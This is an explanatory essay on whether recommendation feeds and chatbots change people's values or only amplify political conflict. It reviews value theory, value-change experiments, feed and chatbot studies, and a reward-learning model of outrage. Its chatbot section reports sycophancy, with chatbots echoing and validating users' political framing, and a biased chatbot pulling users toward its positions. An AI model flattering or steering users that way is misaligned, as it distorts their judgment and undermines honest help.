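# Can AI Change What People Value, or Does It Only Amplify Existing Conflicts?

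## What is a value, and how would we know that one had changed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems choose many of the posts, videos and news items that people see, and chatbots built on large language models (AI systems trained on text to produce language) talk with people about their work, politics and private decisions. Most public worry about the social effects of these systems is that they make existing disagreements worse. This is called amplification. The disagreement becomes more intense, more visible or more hostile, while each side's values stay the same. But AI might also cause a value shift, in which a person or a whole population comes to care about different things than before.

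The two answers call for different remedies. If AI only amplifies existing conflicts, people's values haven't changed, and the remedy is to reduce hostility between the sides, for instance with feeds that reward outrage less. Success could be measured by a drop in hostility. But a change in values need not involve hostility. If millions of people slowly came to value achievement more and loyalty less, they might still get on well with each other, and a platform that had eliminated outrage among its users could still be causing the change. Noticing it would require tracking what people value over years, and responding would require deciding who, if anyone, should influence those values.

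### One job offer, several kinds of change

Suppose a company offers a woman a better-paid job in another city, but her partner would rather stay. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) uses a case like this to separate values from views on a single issue.

Her attitude is her favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing, such as her view that the new city is dreary. Her preference is how she ranks the options, and at the moment she ranks staying above going. If she thinks it would be wrong to accept before her partner has had a say, she is making a moral judgment, which is a verdict on whether a particular act is right or wrong. Her values are broader. A value is a general goal or principle, such as security, achievement or care for others, that guides a person's choices across many situations. At least two of her values bear on this decision, getting ahead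 in her career and looking after the people close to her, and both will matter again when her boss asks for weekend work or her father falls ill. Her value priority is how much one value matters to her relative to the others, and it can differ between a given afternoon and the long run.

The psychologist Milton Rokeach, whose group at Michigan State University began a long series of experiments on value change in 1966, thought that a person has many thousands of attitudes but only a few dozen values. He thought that these values shape the attitudes.

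Attitudes and preferences can therefore change while the values beneath them stay the same. The woman might spend a weekend in the new city, like it, and hear that her partner could find work there. She would now want the job, but she would care about her career and her partner as much as before. Or she could come to care more about her career and still turn the offer down because the pay is low. So whether someone's opinion has changed is weak evidence of whether their values have.

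Formal models of AI influence are mostly about preferences, but different fields mean different things by "preference". Economists usually infer a preference from a choice (a "revealed" preference), while philosophers and some social scientists ask people directly (a "stated" preference). *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) explains this difference and proposes a much wider definition, which includes any mental process that makes a person like or dislike something. Values arguably count as preferences under that definition, but so does a taste in music, and evidence that an AI system changed someone's taste in music is not evidence that it changed their values.

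### The circle of values

Any claim that values have shifted needs a list of values and a way of scoring them. The usual choice is the theory of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, treats values as the criteria by which people judge actions, other people and events, and he counts ten that people in all cultures recognise. They fall into four groups:

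- Openness to change: self-direction (thinking and acting independently), stimulation (novelty and challenge) and hedonism (pleasure), though hedonism borders on self-enhancement.
- Self-enhancement: achievement (personal success) and power (status, and control over people and resources).
- Conservation: security, conformity and tradition.
- Self-transcendence: benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature).

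Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values serve compatible motives, so someone who prizes achievement tends to prize power as well, while values on opposite sides conflict. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere experience both conflicts. The woman with the job offer is caught between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. The circle also divides into values with a personal focus (openness to change and self-enhancement) and values with a social focus (conservation and self-transcendence). Schwartz (2012) and his co-authors later split the ten values into nineteen narrower ones on the same circle.

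The circle is a claim about how people rate values. According to *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, by Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, researchers have tested it in more than 200 samples from over 70 countries. People who rated one value highly tended to rate its neighbours highly too. Ratings of values a quarter-turn apart were weakly related or unrelated, and ratings of opposite values were unrelated or negatively related.

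Respondents to Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire read short descriptions of imaginary people and mark how much each person is like them. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which one description begins "Being very successful is important to her", and someone who answers "very much like me" scores high on achievement. The revised form has 57 descriptions, three for each of the nineteen values, with answers from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Researchers now also give the questionnaire to people who have just talked with a chatbot.

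*A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) points out that most respondents rate most values between "somewhat important" and "very important", because values are by definition things people approve of. Some people also give higher ratings overall, so a raw score alone doesn't show how important a value is to someone compared with their other values. If a woman averages 5 across the whole questionnaire and gives achievement a 5, while a man averages 3 and gives it a 4, her raw score is higher, but achievement is an average value for her and an above-average one for him. Schwartz therefore recommends centring, which means subtracting each person's own average from each of their scores. Her achievement score becomes 0 and his becomes +1.

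Rahman and colleagues describe a drawback of centring. A person's centred scores add up to about zero, so when one rises, others have to fall. Suppose someone scores 4 on all four groups of values, and later scores 5.2 on self-enhancement and still 4 on the rest. If each group has equal weight, her average rises to 4.3. Her centred self-enhancement score goes from 0 to 0.9, and the other three each drop from 0 to −0.3, including self-transcendence, which she rates exactly as before. This effect alone could produce a finding that people "care less about others", so it helps to see the raw scores too.

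### Telling a shift from a widening gap

Four people might score 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a value such as achievement, using the questionnaire's six-point scale. An AI system could affect them in several ways.

| What happens | Person A | Person B | Person C | Person D | Average | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Amplification | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 3.5 | 5 |
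| Shift | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Convergence | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Only the value in mind changes: same day | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Only the value in mind changes: a week later | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 3 |

Amplification lowers the low scores and raises the high ones. The average stays at 3.5, so someone who looked only at averages would see no change. In a shift, everyone moves in the same direction and the gaps between people stay the same. Convergence also leaves the average at 3.5, but the four people's scores become nearly identical. Real data can mix these patterns.

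A person whose score goes from 2 to 1 has changed her values a little, so the amplification row describes people whose existing views have become more extreme. In the purest case of amplification, the scores would stay at 2, 3, 4 and 5, but the four people would dislike each other more. Only a measure of hostility would detect this.

In the last two rows, nobody's long-run values change. Something, perhaps a conversation about careers, has made people think about achievement, and they answer accordingly. Their scores that day are identical to those of people whose values have shifted, so a single questionnaire at the end of a session can't separate the two cases. The momentary change still matters, because Rahman and colleagues note that the values active while a person is deciding best predict the decision, and the woman with the job offer may have to reply that afternoon.

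Averages are also easier to estimate precisely than spreads. An experiment can have enough participants to detect a shift in the average but too few to detect a change in the spread, so a report of "no change in spread" may be weak evidence that the spread stayed the same.

Even a clear rise in a group's average rating can't be credited to an intervention without a comparison group. *Self-Confrontation as a Means of Changing the Values and Behavior* (Pleban, Dyer and colleagues, 1983) describes an attempt in 1980 and 1981 to change the values of new US Army infantry officers. The researchers picked out 178 officers who gave low ratings to national security, physical fitness or a sense of accomplishment. They sent 86 of them a letter saying that their peers rated the value higher and that successful senior officers also rated it highly. By the end of the 14-week training course, the officers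 with letters and those without had both raised their ratings by about one point on a seven-point scale. Pleban and colleagues attributed this to regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme scores to score nearer the average next time, even without an intervention. The course itself may also have had an effect.

### Four tests of a real change

Even if scores have risen more than in a comparison group, there are four things to check before concluding that a value has changed.

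When a person's values change, her views should also change on issues that nobody discussed with her. If a friend only talks the woman into taking the job, she will think differently about that job. If she has come to care more about achievement, she should also think differently about weekend work. Maio and colleagues based an experiment on this idea, in which 175 students at Cardiff University ranked 16 values by importance. Most of the students then saw a made-up ranking in which their fellow students put one of Schwartz's four groups of values on top, read an account of the kind of people who hold such values, and wrote their own explanation for the ranking. Finally, they all ranked 16 new values. Students who had read that their peers prized loyalty and equality ranked the new self-transcendence values, such as honesty and social justice, 2.3 places higher on average than they had ranked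 the old ones. They ranked self-enhancement values, such as wealth, 2.6 places lower, and hardly moved the other two groups. Some values must fall in a ranking when others rise, but that doesn't explain why the drop was almost entirely in the group opposite self-transcendence on Schwartz's circle. *The Structure of Value Change* (Bardi and colleagues, 2009) reports the same pattern outside the laboratory, in four studies that followed people over time.

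The change should also last. Maio's students did their second ranking in the same session, so their result fits the momentary case in the table. Bardi and Goodwin, whose model guided several later experiments, distinguish an automatic route to value change, in which a cue in the surroundings brings a value to mind, from an effortful route, in which a person thinks the value through. The effect of a cue usually fades unless the cue keeps coming back. Researchers don't agree on how long a change must last, and one that lasts more than a day can still depend more on the situation than on the person. *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions* (2026) gives an example in which power and hedonism became more important to the astronauts and then less so, while benevolence dipped and recovered.

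Behaviour can also be evidence that a value has changed. In Rokeach's early experiments, which Pleban and colleagues recount, participants learned that they rated equality lower than their peers did, which conflicted with their view of themselves as fair-minded. They later rated equality higher, and they were more likely than a comparison group to join the NAACP, the American civil-rights organisation, when it solicited them. That is better evidence than a questionnaire, since joining an organisation takes more commitment than answering a question. But behaviour can also change when values don't. In another of Maio and colleagues' experiments, students did better at a puzzle and helped the experimenter less after being reminded of achievement values, and a reminder of benevolence had the opposite effects. It is implausible that a reminder changed the students' values. Unchanged behaviour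 isn't conclusive either. Lake and colleagues cite earlier work in which the importance people gave to tradition predicted how traditionally they behaved a year later, with a correlation of 0.63 among those who rated it highest but only 0.22 among those who rated it lowest. So a value that has become slightly more important to someone, but still ranks low, might not affect their behaviour much yet.

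Finally, people in experiments often guess what the researcher hopes to see and supply it. Partly for this reason, Maio and colleagues used different values before and after. They also told the students that nobody had yet studied the second set, and interviewed everyone at the end. They dropped the data from nine students who suspected something. An interview can't rule out that the students were fitting in with what they took to be their classmates' views.

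### How much adult values move anyway

Whether a small change deserves attention depends on how much values drift on their own. Averages can miss this drift. If the four people in the table went from 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 5, 4, 3 and 2, all four scores would change, but the average and the spread would stay the same. So researchers also compute the correlation between people's scores on two dates. A correlation of 1 means that everyone has kept their place relative to everyone else, and 0 means that the old scores don't help predict the new ones.

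By this measure, adult values are fairly stable. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues) surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times, four years apart. The correlations averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) also found high stability over three years among 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75.

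Lake and colleagues found a lower average correlation, 0.55 over two years among 2,875 Australian adults. Part of the gap probably comes from measurement, since they scored each value from a single item, and a noisy measure lowers correlations. Values tended to be more stable in people who considered them more important. For people who rated a value highly (around the 80th percentile), the correlation averaged 0.77. The contrast was clearest for the value of controlling resources, with a correlation of 0.92 at the 80th percentile and 0.25 at the 20th. Benevolence and security were exceptions, with no clear link between importance and stability.

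People's values change slowly over decades. Smallenbroek and colleagues used two German surveys, one that followed peace activists for 18 years and one that followed a sample of the general population for 26. Values kept changing until about age 40, as people came to place more importance on self-transcendence and conservation and less on self-enhancement. Leijen and colleagues (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, list the likely causes: events that affect a whole society, such as war or an economic crisis, physical ageing, and personal milestones such as marriage or retirement. There is little long-run evidence of this kind. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (2024) counts only two earlier studies that took a true lifespan view of adults.

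If values normally take years to change, a sizeable shift in ten minutes is more likely to be a change in what is on someone's mind than in what they value. Values also drift for ordinary reasons, so researchers who follow AI users for several years will see some change even if AI has no effect, and will need to compare them with similar people who don't use it.

### Experiments that set out to change values

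Psychologists have often tried to change people's values. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) found 25 experiments, in 14 articles, that tried to do this with values on Schwartz's list. The experimenters generally reported a change, which was small to medium where they gave an effect size. The standard measure of effect size, d, is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. Psychologists call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

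Experimenters have used varied methods to try to shift people's values. In one experiment, students familiar with both Chinese and Western culture looked at ten pictures. Western pictures raised their personal-focus values (d = 0.40), and Chinese pictures raised their social-focus values (d = 0.43). In another, German teenagers who watched scenes from the film *Into the Wild* gave more weight to universalism (d = 0.40) and less to conservation. Other experimenters had people think about their own deaths or remember a parent comforting them.

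Only two of the 25 experiments checked on people a month or more later. The better known is in *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014), which reports three experiments with 142 students in all. In a session of about 30 minutes, students read evidence that people are kinder than most of us suppose, ticked off helpful things they had done, described one, and wrote an essay to persuade a panel that helping others matters. A comparison group did similar exercises about the flexibility of personality. The students who had written about helping rated benevolence higher afterwards. In the second experiment they were also more willing to volunteer, and in the third, with 58 students, the increase was still there four weeks later. Russo and colleagues put its size at d = 0.43.

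This is about the best evidence of real value change in the older literature, but it has obvious gaps. The four-week result and the volunteering result come from different students, so no single group passed both tests. Compliance is a serious worry, because a student who has spent half an hour praising kindness can easily guess which answer the experimenter would like. Lake and colleagues also suggest that benevolence may be easy to change, because it doesn't become more stable as people rate it higher.

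The other follow-up, from Japan, is less encouraging. After participants imagined how it would feel to live up to each of their values, they rated those values as more important. Three months later, the increase had lasted for only three: protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues suspect that political talk of justice and order in Japan at the time had been reinforcing at least some of these values.

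Russo and colleagues consider it settled that experimenters can change value ratings, but they regard lasting change as an open question. They also warn of publication bias, since journals tend not to publish experiments that fail. Their search excluded technical reports and anything published before 1992, so the Army's unsuccessful letter is not among the 25. Most of the participants were undergraduates, whose values were probably still settling.

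## How strong is the case that AI only amplifies existing conflicts?

The case for amplification starts from the fact that adult values usually take years to change. People join a social media platform with values and party loyalties they formed long before. To keep their attention, the company's ranking system shows them posts they are likely to react to, and people tend to react to posts that attack the other side. Seeing more of these posts makes them dislike the other side more, so they get angrier without coming to care about anything new. Neil Malhotra of Stanford, who worked on three of the experiments described below, says in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* that "attitudes are very sticky," and if attitudes barely change, values should change even less.

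This argument claims that feeds increase hostility while people's values stay the same. Researchers have tested the first claim many times, with mixed results, but have hardly tested the second.

### How a feed picks posts

X, formerly Twitter, has a chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts a user follows with the newest first. It also has an algorithmic feed, which is the default. Each time someone opens the algorithmic feed, the system goes through roughly these steps:

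1. It gathers candidate posts, including some from accounts that the user doesn't follow.
2. It predicts from past behaviour how likely the user is to react to each post. In April 2023, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Twitter predicted ten kinds of reaction, such as retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.
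3. It combines the predictions into one score per post, in which some reactions count for more than others.
4. It puts the highest-scoring posts at the top and records what the user does with them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a like is worth 1 point and a reply 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like from the user and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A post calling the other party traitors has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.5 = 0.54 and goes first. The calculation includes nothing about politics or anger, and the post would go first even if the user would only reply to say how stupid it is.

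If she does reply, the system will predict that she'll react to similar posts and show her more of them. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a self-reinforcing loop of this kind as a major hypothesis about how feeds polarize people. The system relies on revealed preferences, since it treats a reaction as a sign that the user wants to see the post. If someone asked her whether she wanted to see it, she might say no.

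### Does ranking make feeds more hostile?

A user's feed may be hostile because of the ranking algorithm or because the user chose to follow hostile accounts. Milli and colleagues designed an audit to separate these causes. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers used Twitter's data service to get the ten newest tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, with the two sets shuffled together.

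The tweets the algorithm selected were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations (a unit much like d). They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Readers said the selected tweets made them feel worse about the other side, but by only 0.17 standard deviations.

Users liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better overall, but they rated its political tweets lower than those in their chronological feed. Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. So people's loyalties shape even the feed they would choose on reflection, which is a premise of the amplification argument.

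The evidence that hostile posts attract more reactions is weaker. In an exploratory analysis of data from X in 2024, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile or antidemocratic posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. A feed that promoted political posts could still fill up with hostility, since about a third of the political posts participants saw were hostile or antidemocratic. But that wouldn't explain why Milli and colleagues found so much extra anger among political tweets. The two teams used different definitions and collected their data more than a year apart, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

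### What happens when researchers change the feed

The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, which owns both platforms. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But the chronological feed did not significantly change how far apart the two sides were on issues, or how much people disliked and distrusted those on the other political side (affective polarization).

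*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. For half of the users, the researchers reduced posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups to 36% of what they saw, compared with 54% in the comparison group. The researchers found no effect on any of eight measures, including affective polarization and the extremity of people's views, and could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. Users who saw fewer like-minded posts were more likely to react to the ones they did see. *The 2020 election on Facebook*, a summary from CITAP, a research centre at the University of North Carolina, describes another experiment, in which researchers removed most reshared posts. This greatly reduced the political news people saw but had no significant effect on polarization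 or individual attitudes.

These results fit the amplification argument's premise that people are hard to move, but they also count against the argument. If feeds had been making people more hostile, changing the feeds should have reduced some of that hostility. Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons why it might not have. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median user saw on Facebook, and people also get information from friends and television. Seeing more like-minded content might do more harm than seeing less of it does good. The experiment also couldn't measure the effect of people's previous years on Facebook.

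Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, the final version of which appeared in *Science* in November 2025. They built a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X without the company's help. Experiments on real platforms generally need the platform's cooperation, which *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (Tucker and Allen, 2025) describes as rare. A large language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four.

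In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the experiment. Their feeds were unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension pushed flagged posts down the feeds of one group and inserted extra flagged posts into the feeds of another. Each group had its own comparison group. Participants rated their feelings about the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. About three quarters noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were unlikely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

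Piccardi and colleagues calculate that a change of this size equals about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The change is small compared with what other methods achieve. *Why Depolarization is Hard*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 77 treatments, reports an average improvement of 5.4 points on a similar scale and finds that the improvement fades within two weeks. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long their effect lasted. But people look at feeds every day, so a platform could keep exerting this influence indefinitely.

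This is good evidence that hostile posts make people more hostile. But the researchers did the reordering, so it doesn't show what X's own algorithm does. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's algorithm directly by randomly assigning 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

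About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Among these people, switching to the algorithm moved opinions to the right:

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
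- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

Affective polarization and party allegiance didn't change. Switching off the algorithmic feed had no significant effect on any of these outcomes for people who had been using it.

Gauthier and colleagues trace this asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while liberal posts were only 3% more common. People who switched to the algorithm started following conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they switched back to the chronological feed. This could also explain why moving Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed had so little effect in 2020. The asymmetry might also arise because people who had chosen X's chronological feed differ from other users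 in ways that the researchers couldn't measure.

So X's own algorithm changed opinions without detectably changing hostility, which is nearly the opposite of what the amplification argument predicts. However, the change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. This gives the argument some support, since the feed may have pushed people further in a direction they already leaned, but the sample was too small to be confident about this.

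### Chatbots can echo people or calm them down

A feed chooses among existing posts, but a chatbot writes new text, usually in response to what the user has written. Many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with, flatter or validate the user. *AI Pandering* describes a controlled audit in which chatbots adopted the political framing of the people they talked to. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* cites a survey of over 2,000 people in 70 countries, which found that social platforms were nearly three times as likely as conversations with AI to make people doubt their beliefs. Yet 77% of respondents wanted AI to get better at offering other viewpoints and corrections.

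In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of sycophancy on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from the three months before and the three months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and from the same months a year earlier. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) based on whether it used words and phrases that liberals or conservatives in Congress favoured, and used a detector to estimate which comments ChatGPT had written.

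Replies apparently written by ChatGPT echoed the slant of the original post more strongly than human replies did. This echoing made replies more extreme when liberals answered liberals or conservatives answered conservatives, and modestly more moderate when people answered the other side. Overall, Wang and colleagues report that liberal-leaning writers became more liberal and conservative-leaning writers more conservative after ChatGPT's launch, while hostile language declined.

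However, the overall rise in polarization may be an artefact. Wang and colleagues classified commenters as liberal or conservative using comments from June to November 2021, a period that includes the "before" months of their comparison year. Some commenters would have seemed more partisan than usual in those months, and their later comments would have drifted back towards the centre anyway. This is regression to the mean, as with the Army officers. The published estimates fit this explanation. In the comparison year, the average scores of liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning commenters each moved 0.0029 towards the centre after November. In the year of ChatGPT's launch, the liberal average moved 0.0001 away from the centre and the conservative average moved 0.0003 towards it. So neither group changed much when ChatGPT arrived, and nearly all of the reported polarization comes from the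 drift a year earlier.

The finding about replies doesn't depend on this comparison, but with a score based on vocabulary, a reply can appear to agree with a post just because it repeats the post's phrases. If ChatGPT wrote a comment, the comment's slant may also be weak evidence of what the person who posted it thinks.

Chatbots can also reduce hostility when researchers design them to do so. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,960 American partisans, using chatbots that played a typical supporter of the other party. In one study, 500 people rated the other party 4.3 points warmer out of 100 after talking with such a chatbot about environmental policy for ten minutes. Before the conversation, Democrats greatly underestimated Republicans' support for green products. People whose beliefs about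 the other side became more accurate also tended to warm to it more.

In another of these studies, people had a five-minute chat and then chose between talking to a real opponent and spending three minutes contemplating their own death. Of those who had talked about immigration with a chatbot from the other party, 67% chose the opponent, compared with 61% of those who had talked with a chatbot about cats and dogs. In the final study, warmth rose immediately (d = 0.46), but a week later the difference was only 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero.

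A chatbot's effect on polarization depends on how the conversation is designed. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) had 527 people either argue with a chatbot about issues such as postal voting or write an essay alone. Arguing for one's own side against a chatbot reduced affective polarization more than playing devil's advocate did (d = 0.21). Overall, the chatbots did no better than the essays, although only 58 people wrote essays. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), the chatbots that reduced polarization were those that broke expectations by disagreeing with someone from their own party or agreeing with someone from the other.

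Existing loyalties also limit how much a chatbot can persuade people. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had first read that it was biased against their side.

These chatbot studies support part of the amplification argument. If some hostility comes from mistaken beliefs about what opponents want, that hostility can rise or fall without anyone's values changing. But the studies also show that AI doesn't always make conflict worse.

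### Did anyone check that values stayed the same?

Personal values are not among the main outcomes of any of these studies. Some of the researchers did record something related.

| Study | Hostility to the other side | Opinions | Closest thing to a measure of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Rose slightly, right after each tweet | Not measured | Whether users wanted to see similar tweets |
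| Guess and colleagues | No significant change | No significant change | None reported |
| Nyhan and colleagues | No measurable change | No measurable change | Respect for election norms |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Rose or fell with exposure to hostile posts | Not a main outcome | A values questionnaire, beforehand only |
| Gauthier and colleagues | No significant change | Moved right when the algorithm was switched on | A ranking of policy areas |
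| Wang and colleagues | Hostile wording fell | Wording reportedly became more extreme | None |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Fell, but mostly recovered within a week | Beliefs about opponents became more accurate | Attitudes to green products, beforehand |
| Zhu and colleagues | Fell, depending on the design | Moved towards the other side | Support for democratic norms |

A study that measures only polarization can't show that values stayed fixed. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues came closest to testing this. They asked participants about their personal values in the opening survey but not in the closing one. In the larger half of the experiment, with roughly 360 people in each group, they could probably have detected a shift of about d = 0.2 by repeating those questions.

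Zhu and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that values would have stayed the same. People who argued for their own side with a chatbot became less hostile, but their support for democratic norms fell compared with the essay writers' (d = 0.35). Support for democratic norms isn't one of Schwartz's values, and this is a single result with a small comparison group. Still, it suggests a drop in hostility can hide a change in people's principles.

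Amplification also does not easily explain opinions that all move in one direction. If a feed only amplified existing divisions, Democrats would move left, Republicans would move right, and the average would stay about the same. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, the average moved right. Chatbots can have a similar effect. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment by Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington and her colleagues, in which people moved towards a politically biased chatbot's position whichever party they supported. In one task, they acted as a city's mayor, divided a budget between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare, discussed it with the chatbot, and then divided it again.

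A defender of the amplification view can reply that these are changes in opinion, which can happen without any change in values. Suppose a woman sees a lot of posts about crime and starts to rank crime above health care as a political issue. She may care about security as much as before but now believe that crime is rising. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary from the University of St.Gallen, the home institution of one of the X researchers, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than party identity and other deeper political identities, which might take much longer than a few weeks to change.

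This is a good objection to treating the X experiment as proof of value change. But it doesn't show that AI only amplifies conflict, because moving a group's opinions in one direction is more than amplification. It also leaves open whether the woman's values changed, since she would also rank crime higher if she had come to care more about security. To find out, researchers would have to ask her about matters the posts never mentioned, such as whether she would now prefer a safe job to an exciting one.

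The stability of adult values doesn't prove that AI only amplifies existing conflicts either, because the correlations in long-term surveys would stay just as high if everyone came to value achievement more by the same amount.

Feed experiments could miss a shift like that even if they measured values. They compare people whose feeds the researchers changed with other users of the same platform over the same months. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking also affects what people post, since users learn to produce what the algorithm ranks highly. If those posts slowly changed what people value, they would affect both groups, and the experiment might find no difference.

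## How could rewarding some thoughts and feelings change what a person values?

People who post on social media learn which of their posts get noticed, and many adjust what they write. Someone who writes differently for long enough might also come to care about different things. This process is called selective reinforcement, which means rewarding some thoughts, feelings or statements more than others, so that the rewarded ones become more frequent.

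Suppose a woman often posts about the schools in her town. Some of her posts are indignant and others are fair-minded. Selective reinforcement could change her values in five steps:

1. She expresses both kinds of thought.
2. Her indignant posts earn more likes and replies than her fair-minded ones, or a chatbot praises her indignation more warmly.
3. She expresses indignation more often.
4. She looks at what she has been writing and concludes that she must care a great deal about punishing wrongdoers.
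5. This conclusion becomes part of her identity and guides her in other matters, such as how she treats a colleague who makes a mistake.

The evidence is weaker for the later steps. Researchers have good evidence that step 3 happens on social media. Psychologists tested versions of step 4 long before chatbots existed, with mixed results. Researchers have very little evidence about step 5, and no study has followed the same people through all the steps.

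### A model of the first three steps

Researchers often describe learning from rewards with a simple rule:

Q(new) = Q + a(r − Q)

Q is the reward a person expects from a certain kind of statement, and r is the reward she actually gets. The learning rate, a, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each experience moves her expectation. Q goes up if a post does better than she expected and down if it does worse.

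Suppose the woman initially expects a reward of 0.4 from each kind of post, and her learning rate is 0.1. Indignant posts earn an average reward of 0.6 and fair-minded ones 0.2. After one indignant post, the reward she expects from indignant posts rises to 0.4 + 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.42. After one fair-minded post, the reward she expects from fair-minded posts falls to 0.4 + 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.4) = 0.38.

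A second rule, called softmax, turns these expectations into choices. The probability that her next post is indignant is 1 / (1 + e^(−5 × D)), where D is her expectation for indignation minus her expectation for fair-mindedness, and 5 is her sensitivity to that difference. At a sensitivity of 0 she would choose at random, and at a very high sensitivity she would nearly always choose the kind she expects to be better rewarded.

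| Rewards received for each kind of post | Expectation: indignant | Expectation: fair-minded | Share of indignant posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 55% |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 79% |
| Very many | 0.60 | 0.20 | 88% |

So a modest difference in rewards can move her from an even mix of posts to about four indignant posts in five. This can happen without her noticing the pattern or anyone planning it.

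But this model describes what she expresses and includes no measure of what she values. She might think her indignant posts are shallow and write them anyway because people read them. In the model, the habit would also fade. If both kinds of post began to earn 0.4, the share of indignant posts would fall from 79% to about 61% after ten more rewards for each. If she had really come to value punishing wrongdoers, her indignation should outlast the likes and also appear where nobody rewards it, such as in an anonymous questionnaire.

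### Likes and outrage

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (William Brady and colleagues, 2021), the best-known test of step 3, predates ChatGPT. It analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. When users got more likes and shares for expressing moral outrage, they tended to express more of it later. Brady and colleagues found the same effect in two experiments with 240 people, so it is less likely that some outside event caused both the likes and the outrage. People also learned from what others around them posted. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, the likes and shares users received made less difference.

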